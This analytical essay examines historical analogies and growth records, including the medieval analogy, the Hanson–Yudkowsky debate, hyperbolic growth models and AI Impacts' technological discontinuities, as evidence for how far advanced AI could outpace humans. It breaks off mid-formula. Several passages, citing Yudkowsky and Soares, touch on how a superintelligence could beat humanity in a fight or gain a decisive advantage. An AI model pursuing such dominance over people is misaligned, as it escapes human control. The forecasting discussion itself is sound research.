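# Historical analogies for forecasting how far advanced AI could outpace humans

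## The question and the argument from history

Forecasters who ask how far artificial intelligence (AI) could outpace humans rely heavily on historical analogies. A historical analogy is an inference that a future case will resemble a past one because the two share some feature or cause. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the future one. The future case is usually superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. No such system exists to measure, so much of the evidence has to come from the past.

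The question is how much more capable than humans AI could become. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), separates this from the question of how easily AI could reach that level. A person can hold a view on the first question without any view on when such an AI will arrive or whether it would be safe.

The best-known analogy compares us with the Middle Ages. Set out in steps, it runs:

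1. In about a thousand years, people built up technology that nobody in the eleventh century could have foreseen or, on being shown it, understood (an air conditioner is the stock example).
2. An AI could do the research work of a thousand such years, or many thousands, in a short time.
3. So an AI could come to stand to us as we stand to the eleventh century.

The conclusion also depends on a premise that people rarely state, which is that the thinking produced the progress. Those thousand years also brought a growing population, mines, instruments, time for experiments to finish, and many failures to learn from. An AI that did a thousand years' worth of thinking in a month would have to do without these things or get them quickly.

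The first premise seems to reflect a difference in accumulated knowledge, meaning the skills, tools and ideas that people pass to one another and to later generations. People in 1050 had brains much like ours. A child born then and raised today would presumably learn to use a telephone as easily as anyone else, and might grow up to design them.

### Three measures of the gap

A capability gap is how much better an AI does than people, and there are at least three ways to measure it. One is the score on a shared task, such as a chess rating or the share of a set of problems solved. Another is technological lead, measured as the number of years people would have needed to reach the same technology by themselves. The last is success in a contest, such as a war or a competition for a market or territory.

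The medieval analogy is about how many years ahead one side is, but the people who use it often want to conclude who would win a contest. *We'd Lose* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The chapter's listed topics include how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how long a superintelligence would need to develop a "decisive technological advantage". The word "decisive" matters because only some leads determine who wins.

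Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, had a long technical lead but displaced almost nobody. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects a debate that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson conducted in blog posts in late 2008, discusses his case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which would in turn help them build still better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked documents that later became the web. The web did not reach the public until the 1990s. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. As Hanson tells it, the tools do not seem to have made their builders radically more productive, even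 at improving the tools, which was the task that mattered most to the plan.

Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and that having a few key ideas early is worth much less than it seems. He doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Yudkowsky thought the whole comparison was misconceived. He thought that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, and that this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

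A small difference on one measure can also accompany a large difference on another. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other societies through what it calls relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning, with no significant difference in brains. If that reading is right, a modest lead was enough to win outright. A forecaster who infers one measure from another should therefore explain how the first leads to the second.

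### Faster, more numerous or better

The claim that an AI could do the work of a thousand years can mean that it thinks faster, runs in many copies, or thinks better. Historical evidence applies differently to each.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement compares the speeds of transistors and neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of roughly ten million. If it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of a single neural spike, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person and could do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies presents the figure as a statement about what physics allows, not a prediction of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. The figure covers the signal a neuron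 sends but leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron sends it, for which researchers have no agreed figure. The comparison therefore supports the claim that very fast thought is possible, but has no bearing on how long a clinical trial takes.

No group of people has ever thought 10,000 times faster than its neighbours, so there is no direct precedent for such a speed advantage. The medieval analogy substitutes calendar time for speed, using a thousand years of thinking at ordinary speed as a model for five weeks at 10,000 times that speed. This substitution is fair to the extent that the speed of thinking was what limited progress during those thousand years.

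Copies have a much better precedent than speed, because the number of people doing research has grown enormously and one can look at what the extra people achieved. Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on why this century may be unusually consequential, rests part of its case on the idea that productivity might explode if someone could copy human minds. But copies are a poor substitute for speed when each piece of work depends on the result of the one before. A hundred researchers working for one year can't build on ninety-nine earlier years of results, as a single researcher could in the last year of a century.

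That leaves quality, about which recorded history offers almost no evidence because human brains hardly changed over that period. The one large precedent is the evolution of humans from earlier apes, but its effects are hard to separate from those of the language and culture that developed with it. The discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* distinguishes two senses of "intelligence": an individual's cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, people became vastly more able to achieve their goals, while their individual cognitive abilities improved little if at all. The medieval analogy is therefore evidence about what more accumulated work can do, not about what a better mind could do, although people often cite it for the latter.

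### When does a past case count as evidence?

Much of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about method. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact, and both thought long-run trends gave some indication of the future, though not a strong one. According to Hanson, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

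Hanson had recently argued, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that economists can reasonably see history as a series of abrupt jumps from one growth era to a faster one, and that another jump may be coming. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could learn much about AI from such a series. His reasons depend on the difference between taking an outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out, and taking an inside view, which means predicting from how the case at hand works.

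In the chapter "The Weak Inside View" of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky explains when the inside and outside views are each useful. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they understand every part precisely. Someone planning an ordinary project does better to ask how long such projects usually take, since planners are optimistic and unforeseen problems arise. But where the underlying causes have changed, Yudkowsky thinks the outside view fails too, and people end up arguing over which past cases are "similar". The best anyone can do then, he thinks, is to picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side.

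His example is Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. He did not object to someone in 2008 extrapolating the trend to 2015, but he did object to extrapolating it past the arrival of superintelligence. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced the trend, and that cause would be gone if minds a million times faster replaced them.

Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* makes the same point with sleep. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours. The prediction is weaker for a cat, and weaker still for death, which Plato in the dialogue wants to treat as a kind of sleep.

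Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that "surface" and "deep" are the wrong labels. Every comparison keeps some details and drops others, and which ones to keep depends on the purpose. If a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colour, that likeness helps in deciding whether the hammer would look good on a wall, but not in working out how hard the hammer is to carry. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth had already found features that matter for the creation of machine minds, and that the earlier transitions were similar in those features.

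Yudkowsky replied by asking where the category came from. We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or we can predict it from the chemistry of the poison and of his nerves, without having seen any such death. Only the prediction from chemistry has a chance of holding if circumstances change. Yudkowsky thought that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI almost assumed the conclusion. He asked whether "things that do sudden growth speedups" was really the whole basis for the group.

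Hanson said it was not. He argued that the cases shared a mechanism, in which growth speeds up because it gains a new way to feed back on itself, and that thousands of researchers had tested their ideas about such systems over decades. In a later comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he put the point more mildly, saying that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and that the key issue is how well grounded the abstractions are.

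By this stage Hanson and Yudkowsky are closer than either seems to have noticed, since neither relies on resemblance alone. Hanson justifies his reference class by a cause, and Yudkowsky objects that Hanson describes the cause too coarsely to see that AI would change it. Hanson does have a point about training. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that the similarities people see between cases depend on their knowledge and experience, so what looks superficial to an outsider may be structural to an economist. But an AI theorist can say the same of his own categories, so expertise alone will not settle which categories to use.

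Yudkowsky seems to be right that a trend produced by human thought is an unreliable guide to what happens once something else does the thinking. But his alternative gives little indication of how large the change would be. He says it supports the claim that "Things should speed up here" but not a claim that some doubling time will halve. To convey scale, he compares self-improving AI to the dawn of life, though he says he means this only as an answer to "How large an event?" and not as an extrapolation. This is still a historical analogy, and it rests on a single case. Hanson put the chance that his series of transitions would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, so he did not treat the pattern as a law.

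### Three tests

Forecasters mostly have no way to put a number on how far AI could outpace humans except by using past cases. How much those cases can tell them depends on whether the past and future cases share a cause, how many of the past cases are independent, and whether someone chose them for their outcome.

The first test rarely has a plain yes-or-no answer. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that the newest tools, together with all the older ones, have always built the next generation of tools, so machines that improve machines would continue a familiar process. If he is right, the cause is shared, but the gap to expect is smaller, because in his account even the largest technology companies contribute only modestly to the world economy and depend on it entirely. Yudkowsky would answer that no earlier tool replaced the engineer. Both descriptions can be true, so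 it is more useful to say which part of the old cause carries over and which part AI would change. In the medieval case, the part that most plausibly carries over is the quantity of research work.

Almost every analogy in this field rests on very few cases. Holtz objected that one forecast of future economic transitions was based on just two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last, either, and that any forecast needs some model of how often such changes happen. Both are right, because a tiny sample justifies wide uncertainty but doesn't make "nothing will change" the default. The two transitions also aren't independent, since industry grew up in societies that farming already fed, and this makes the sample even weaker evidence. Similarly, the rise of modern technology since the eleventh century is a single case, however many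 inventions it contains.

The debate shows why the last test is necessary. Hanson offered the example of Engelbart, who failed. Yudkowsky asked in return what distinguished Engelbart from the two previous occasions on which something had successfully taken over the world. Both examples were sound, but each man chose his knowing how it had ended. A forecaster needs the whole list, including the failed attempts. Hanson partly describes this list in his opening post in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He writes that sets of tools do sometimes improve one another unusually fast, but these bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three in all of history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

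The medieval analogy has the same weakness, because it uses the most recent thousand years. An Egyptian scribe carried forward from 2500 BC to 1500 BC would have found horses, chariots and better bronze, but he would have recognised many of the ploughs, boats and documents. A thousand years of human thought can therefore produce different amounts of progress, so converting an AI's research into "years of progress" requires specifying which years.

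## Long-run growth records

Humans achieved much more in the last thousand years than in the thousand years after 2500 BC, and economists have tried to measure the difference. David Roodman estimates in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, although someone who looks only at the past century may take steady growth to be normal. Several forecasters conclude from the longer record that another large acceleration would be consistent with history.

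Researchers disagree about whether the long-run growth record shows a few separate jumps or a single curve that has been steepening throughout. The two readings lead to different projections.

### Growth in separate jumps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, worked out the series of jumps that he later cited against Yudkowsky. He started from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the market value of everything the world produces. World product was not recorded before modern times, so De Long had inferred it from population estimates, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones from genetics, then fitted a combination of exponential curves to the resulting 54 data points, which go back to two million BC. Each exponential curve has a fixed doubling time, and Hanson calls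 a long stretch of history dominated by one curve a growth mode.

His preferred fit has three modes. For comparison he added an earlier one, the growth of the largest animal brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
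| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 590-fold |

Hanson projected the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by 144, the exact speed-up from farming to industry, gives a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks. The speed-up from hunting to farming gives 1.3 weeks, and the one from brains to hunting gives a little over two weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several million-fold in a year.

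The three answers agree closely, but they come from only three ratios, one of which compares the size of animals' brains with the size of the human economy. Hanson noted that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product. The result also depends heavily on how the past is divided. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the same history almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%), but it splits the industrial era into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. The same arithmetic then gives a next doubling time between under three weeks and four years. Two descriptions of the past that fit the data almost equally well therefore lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The published forecast changed accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By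 the December 2000 revision of the paper, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

He checked the method against history. Using only data up to 1900, the four-exponential model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold. This is a decent result for the simpler model, but the industrial mode was already under way in 1900. Forecasting the next mode is more like trying, in 1600, to predict industry from farming data alone.

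The 6.3-year doubling time is also problematic because the world economy has never doubled that fast. In Hanson's fit, the world was midway through a slow transition, doubling about every fifteen years and moving toward doubling about every six. The doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years, so if anything growth has since slowed.

Hanson's explanation for why growth comes in modes is much the same as the one he later gave Yudkowsky. He argued that fast bursts of growth nearly always run out, in this case because the size of the surrounding economy limits them, and that very rarely one raises the rest of the economy to its pace. He suggested science as a candidate for such an exception. The number of scientific journals has doubled roughly every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. On this account, part of the old economy was growing at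 the industrial rate long before world product was.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The other reading has no jumps. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the thing that is growing. If *y* is the size of the economy, or of the population, the rule is:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. When *B* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

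In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the exact day, which is now only weeks away. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had halved by 2020.

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technical change gave a reason for the curve. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough, so technology improves faster when the population is larger. In a poor farming society, better technology mostly feeds more people and leaves each of them about as poor as before, so population rises in step with technology. The larger population then has still more ideas, so population growth rises with population. Roodman (2020) explains in *On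 the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer tested this by assembling population estimates going back a million years and regressing the growth rate between successive dates on population size. With data up to 1960, he estimated *B* at 1.22.

Roodman uses a small example to show why technology matters so much here. Suppose one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. If people double the first three, output doubles, as though they had built a second copy of the economy. If they double technology too, output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, enough to triple every input, and output goes up ninefold.

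Roodman's own model applies the hyperbolic rule to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. It adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that a plague in one century lowers output in the next. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the last. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. When the model is run forward from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. In the model, the probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

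Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He points out that inventions spread instantly in the model but take time to spread in reality, and that this delay alone rules out infinity. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output could become very large, most plausibly through AI. He also notes that his uncertainty range doesn't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Since that is the main reason for doubt, the 1 in 10^69 figure deserves little weight.

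Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to each date and checking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the predicted range. A correct model would rarely produce such runs. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is roughly what people who believe growth comes in jumps had been saying.

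### How good are the ancient numbers?

Both models depend on estimates of how many people were alive at dates as early as 5000 BC. Even Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is just four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, as far as he could tell, to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not used, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates. The better-grounded ones conflicted at least weakly with a smooth acceleration. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

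Errors in early population estimates can create or remove an apparent acceleration in growth. Suppose the estimates show the population doubling between AD 1 and 1500. If the true figure for AD 1 was a third lower, the population tripled. If it was 50% higher, the population grew by only a third. The growth rates in those two cases differ by a factor of nearly four.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had reviewed a draft, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. But he thought that discarding them should mostly return people to their prior beliefs, and that smooth acceleration was the better starting point because it needs fewer parameters than three separate exponentials. He added that three exponentials are a terrible fit for growth since 1500, the period with the best data. He also suspected that people take the three-exponential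 model seriously only because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

Roodman replied, also under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when any value above zero produces the same explosion, only at a different speed. He granted that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", and that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. But he did not find separate jumps reassuring, because if each mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the mode after Hanson's next one could arrive within days.

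Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that either picture leaves a dramatic acceleration this century plausible. He admits, though, that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, so Hanson's projection is a best guess about what happens if they do. Garfinkel suspects that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on its rate. This is his favourite alternative to smooth acceleration, and it has no pattern to extend. The ancient data don't seem to be able to rule it out. The only acceleration that everyone in the dispute accepts is the one around the Industrial Revolution, and we can't tell from a single case how large the next would be.

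### Remembered milestones

Some writers count great events instead of using population figures. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber measures history in 80-year lifetimes counted back from 2040. In his list, modern humans begin to leave Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow appears at 256, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, and so on, with each interval half as long as the one before. The personal computer and the web come half a lifetime before 2040. If the pattern continues, the intervals shrink to zero in 2040.

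He then gives reasons not to trust the list. He was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence, and cannot expect to live long past 2040, so he has a motive to predict it within his lifetime. He also suggests that a historian in 1525 could have applied the same method to European printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540.

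Schmidhuber suggests that the apparent acceleration comes from the way people remember history. If historians give equal space to the last lifetime, the two lifetimes before it, the four before those, and so on, important events will seem to come faster and faster towards whatever year they are writing in, because the periods get shorter. The categories are also loose enough to fit many different events. His entry for eight lifetimes before 2040, or about 1400, covers the Mongol empire, guns, Western printing, the Reformation and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. The entry for 2020, a quarter of a lifetime before 2040, was still blank when he wrote, and either language models or a pandemic could fill it.

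World product is harder to distort in this way because it is meant to count all output, remembered or not. But Hanson's method still requires someone to decide which few changes in history were fundamental, and its forecast of the next doubling time depends on that decision.

### A century of steady growth

Rich countries have the best data, and their growth has hardly accelerated for a century. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, puts growth in output per head at the economic frontier at about 2% a year since 1900. He sees no sign of acceleration and some evidence of a slowdown. These economies became many times larger over that period, so their growth should have sped up if size alone drove it.

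Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grows by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. The percentage rate therefore falls over time, since a rise from 100 to 102 is 2% but a rise from 200 to 202 is only 1%. Professional forecasts also fit this additive pattern. For earlier centuries, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity grew in a straight line with occasional breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly increments became larger. This looks more like separate jumps than Kremer's curve, although it concerns productivity, not total output.

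People who expect explosive growth have a good explanation for why growth held steady for a century. In Kremer's model, extra output leads to more people, but this feedback loop broke once richer families began to have fewer children. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. An AI that could do a person's job would restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more computers much faster than into more adults.

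Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review this argument and about a dozen others for and against explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world product exceeds its previous record by more than 30%. In their basic model, output equals technology multiplied by capital raised to the power β, and capital includes the machines that do the work. They use a single number, the returns to research, to summarise how new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if that number and β add up to more than 1. The best estimate they have of the returns to research for the United States economy is 0.32, so β only needs to exceed 0.68. β would be 1 if doubling all capital doubled output.

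They then ask whether adding AI workers could produce fast growth even without technological progress. Based on their estimate of how much computation a brain performs, hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved about a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. This assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain and that AI workers are as productive as the average American.

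Erdil and Besiroglu weigh this against regulation, shortages of land and energy, people's preference for human services, and the possibility that tasks that can't be automated will hold back the rest of the economy. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn that this estimate applies economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them.

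This seems to be the strongest version of the argument from growth, and it barely depends on the ancient data. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would find the basic picture persuasive even if it were a poor account of economic history. This version also tends to give lower growth estimates. They describe an earlier model of Hanson's in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to about 40%, a doubling time of roughly two years. That is about fifty times as long as the doubling time he got by extending the series of modes.

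### Growth and the gap

All these series measure how fast the world economy grows, not a capability gap. World product is the sum of everyone's output, so it could double every month without anyone getting ahead, as long as everyone shared in the increase. Kremer's mechanism depends on ideas spreading from where they are found to everywhere else, which works against a large technological lead.

Faster growth makes a given head start a larger advantage. If output doubles every nineteen years, someone a year ahead has about 4% more. If it doubles every 2.3 weeks, someone a year ahead has several million times as much, provided that those behind cannot copy or buy what the leader has. The growth record contains no information about whether they could.

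Christiano comes closest to describing such a gap in his reply to Garfinkel. He suspects that apparent jumps in the world total occur when a small group that has been outgrowing everyone else for some time becomes large enough to affect the total noticeably. An automated part of the economy might double every year or two but barely affect the total until it made up perhaps a tenth of it. The gap between the automated sector and the rest would then open well before world growth changed much.

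Hanson's fit offers a clue about who prevails, and so about what happens to people outside the fast-growing part of the economy. It includes a number for how far each new mode of growth replaced the old one or worked alongside it. Farming mostly replaced hunting, since the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry mostly complemented farming, because better farming freed workers for the factories and the factories improved the farms. An AI economy could resemble either, and with only one past transition of each kind, the record gives no reason to expect one over the other.

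## Sudden jumps in individual technologies

A single technology can leap far ahead without raising world economic output much. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, spent about five years searching history for discontinuities, its term for single advances that put a technology many years ahead of its previous trend. If discontinuities are common, a sudden large lead for AI would have plenty of precedents, but if they are rare or occur only on certain kinds of measure, anyone who predicts one for AI needs a specific reason to expect it.

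### How a jump becomes a number of years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of possible sudden jumps from Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty on the group's website and Google image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with historical records. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They never started or never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

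For each new record, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how long it would have taken to reach that level. They treated the trend as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly some other shape. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

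A discontinuity is large if it equals at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if one of the researchers judged it a clear break from a well-formed trend. They needed the second test because records often lie well ahead of any best-guess line when the trend is sparse or noisy.

### Ten large jumps

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports 63 events that each put at least one trend ten or more years ahead. It gives the number of trends studied as 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary, and AI Impacts' tables have 38. Ten of the events caused large, robust discontinuities, whose sizes are listed in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020).

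| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
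| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

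The other 53 events were smaller or less robust. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or roughly one in ten over a century. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had supposed, though still not very common. Even in technologies that people had nominated because they seemed to have sudden jumps, most of the progress happened outside the large, robust ones.

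### Explosives by weight and by price

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it, so TNT scores 1. The highest score rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder, around AD 800, to a little under 2 for the best chemical explosive of 1942, an average of one doubling every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, an increase of eleven more doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

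The same bomb was not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same blast. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of making one more early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same blast cost about $5,600. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises their cost to $111,000 a ton. These figures are uncertain, because the price of the bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral questioning the pilot just before take-off, and the TNT price leaves out everything in a conventional bomb except the explosive. Still, they give no sign of a saving comparable to the 2,400-fold gain in power by weight. A rough estimate of $400 a ton for weapons that the United States planned in 2013 suggests that the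 large savings came later.

Progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and usually find plenty of small ones. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers this explanation and counts the bomb as some support for it. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later post by Richard Korzekwa, who had worked on the study, one reader strongly disagreed. The reader thought the price comparison missed the important fact that physics allowed an explosive about a million times denser in energy than any chemical one. The reader has a point, since an aircraft can carry only so much weight, so the explosive's power per unit of weight determines how much one aircraft can destroy.

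The same reader argued that the masses of uranium atoms and of the fragments they split into would have predicted the bomb's importance far better than any trend in explosives. The difference in mass gives the energy released, so a physicist could have estimated the size of the jump before anyone had built anything. This is Yudkowsky's case for the inside view with a better example than most, but AI forecasters have no comparable calculation.

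Timing also helps explain why the jump was so large. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time physicists discovered the bomb was possible, it was already worth building. The United States started almost as soon as the idea looked feasible, and no one had had an earlier chance to make weaker, cheaper versions.

### A slow telegraph

Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by steamship, which took about nine days. Queen Victoria's 98-word message over the first cable took 16 hours, a rate of about six words an hour. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

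That figure depends on one slow transmission, President Buchanan's reply, which was 149 words long and took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that rate the cable would have been faster than the ship for messages of up to about 3,400 words. The jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures it for a message of 140 characters, a length chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". The cable failed after about six weeks, and another eight years passed before a lasting one replaced it.

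The jump does not appear on a broader measure, the amount of information a link could carry multiplied by the distance it covered. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in this measure between 1840 and 2015.

### The Great Eastern and the shape of the curve

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's passenger ship, the Great Eastern, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, because the researchers had no full record of the world's largest ships. If those warships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

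But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially. A hyperbola, the kind of curve Roodman fitted to world output, matches their growth well and reaches infinite size in about 1869. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, and no ship could have been much further ahead, because on that curve ships of every size were due within a decade or so. The hyperbola soon stopped fitting, but in 1858 it fitted the record at least as well as the exponential did, so no one could have determined from the data alone whether the ship was four centuries early or one decade early.

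Nuño Sempere, who checked the Great Eastern independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, had the same problem with the time needed to travel around the world. When he extrapolated the time itself, Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend. When he treated each halving of the time as equal progress, it was 27.5 years ahead. The switch to liners and trains around 1870 was 740 years ahead by the first method and 1,986 by the second. The first method would also eventually predict negative travel times.

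### Crossing a threshold

Four of the ten large jumps are in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and Grace has a good explanation for at least two of them. A vehicle's speed counts towards the record only if it can cross the whole ocean. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged a few years later, but it flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years aircraft became faster and flew further without affecting the Atlantic record. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, roughly quadrupling the record speed.

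For ballistic missiles the jump follows from simple physics. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its launch speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range is

range = *v*² / *g*

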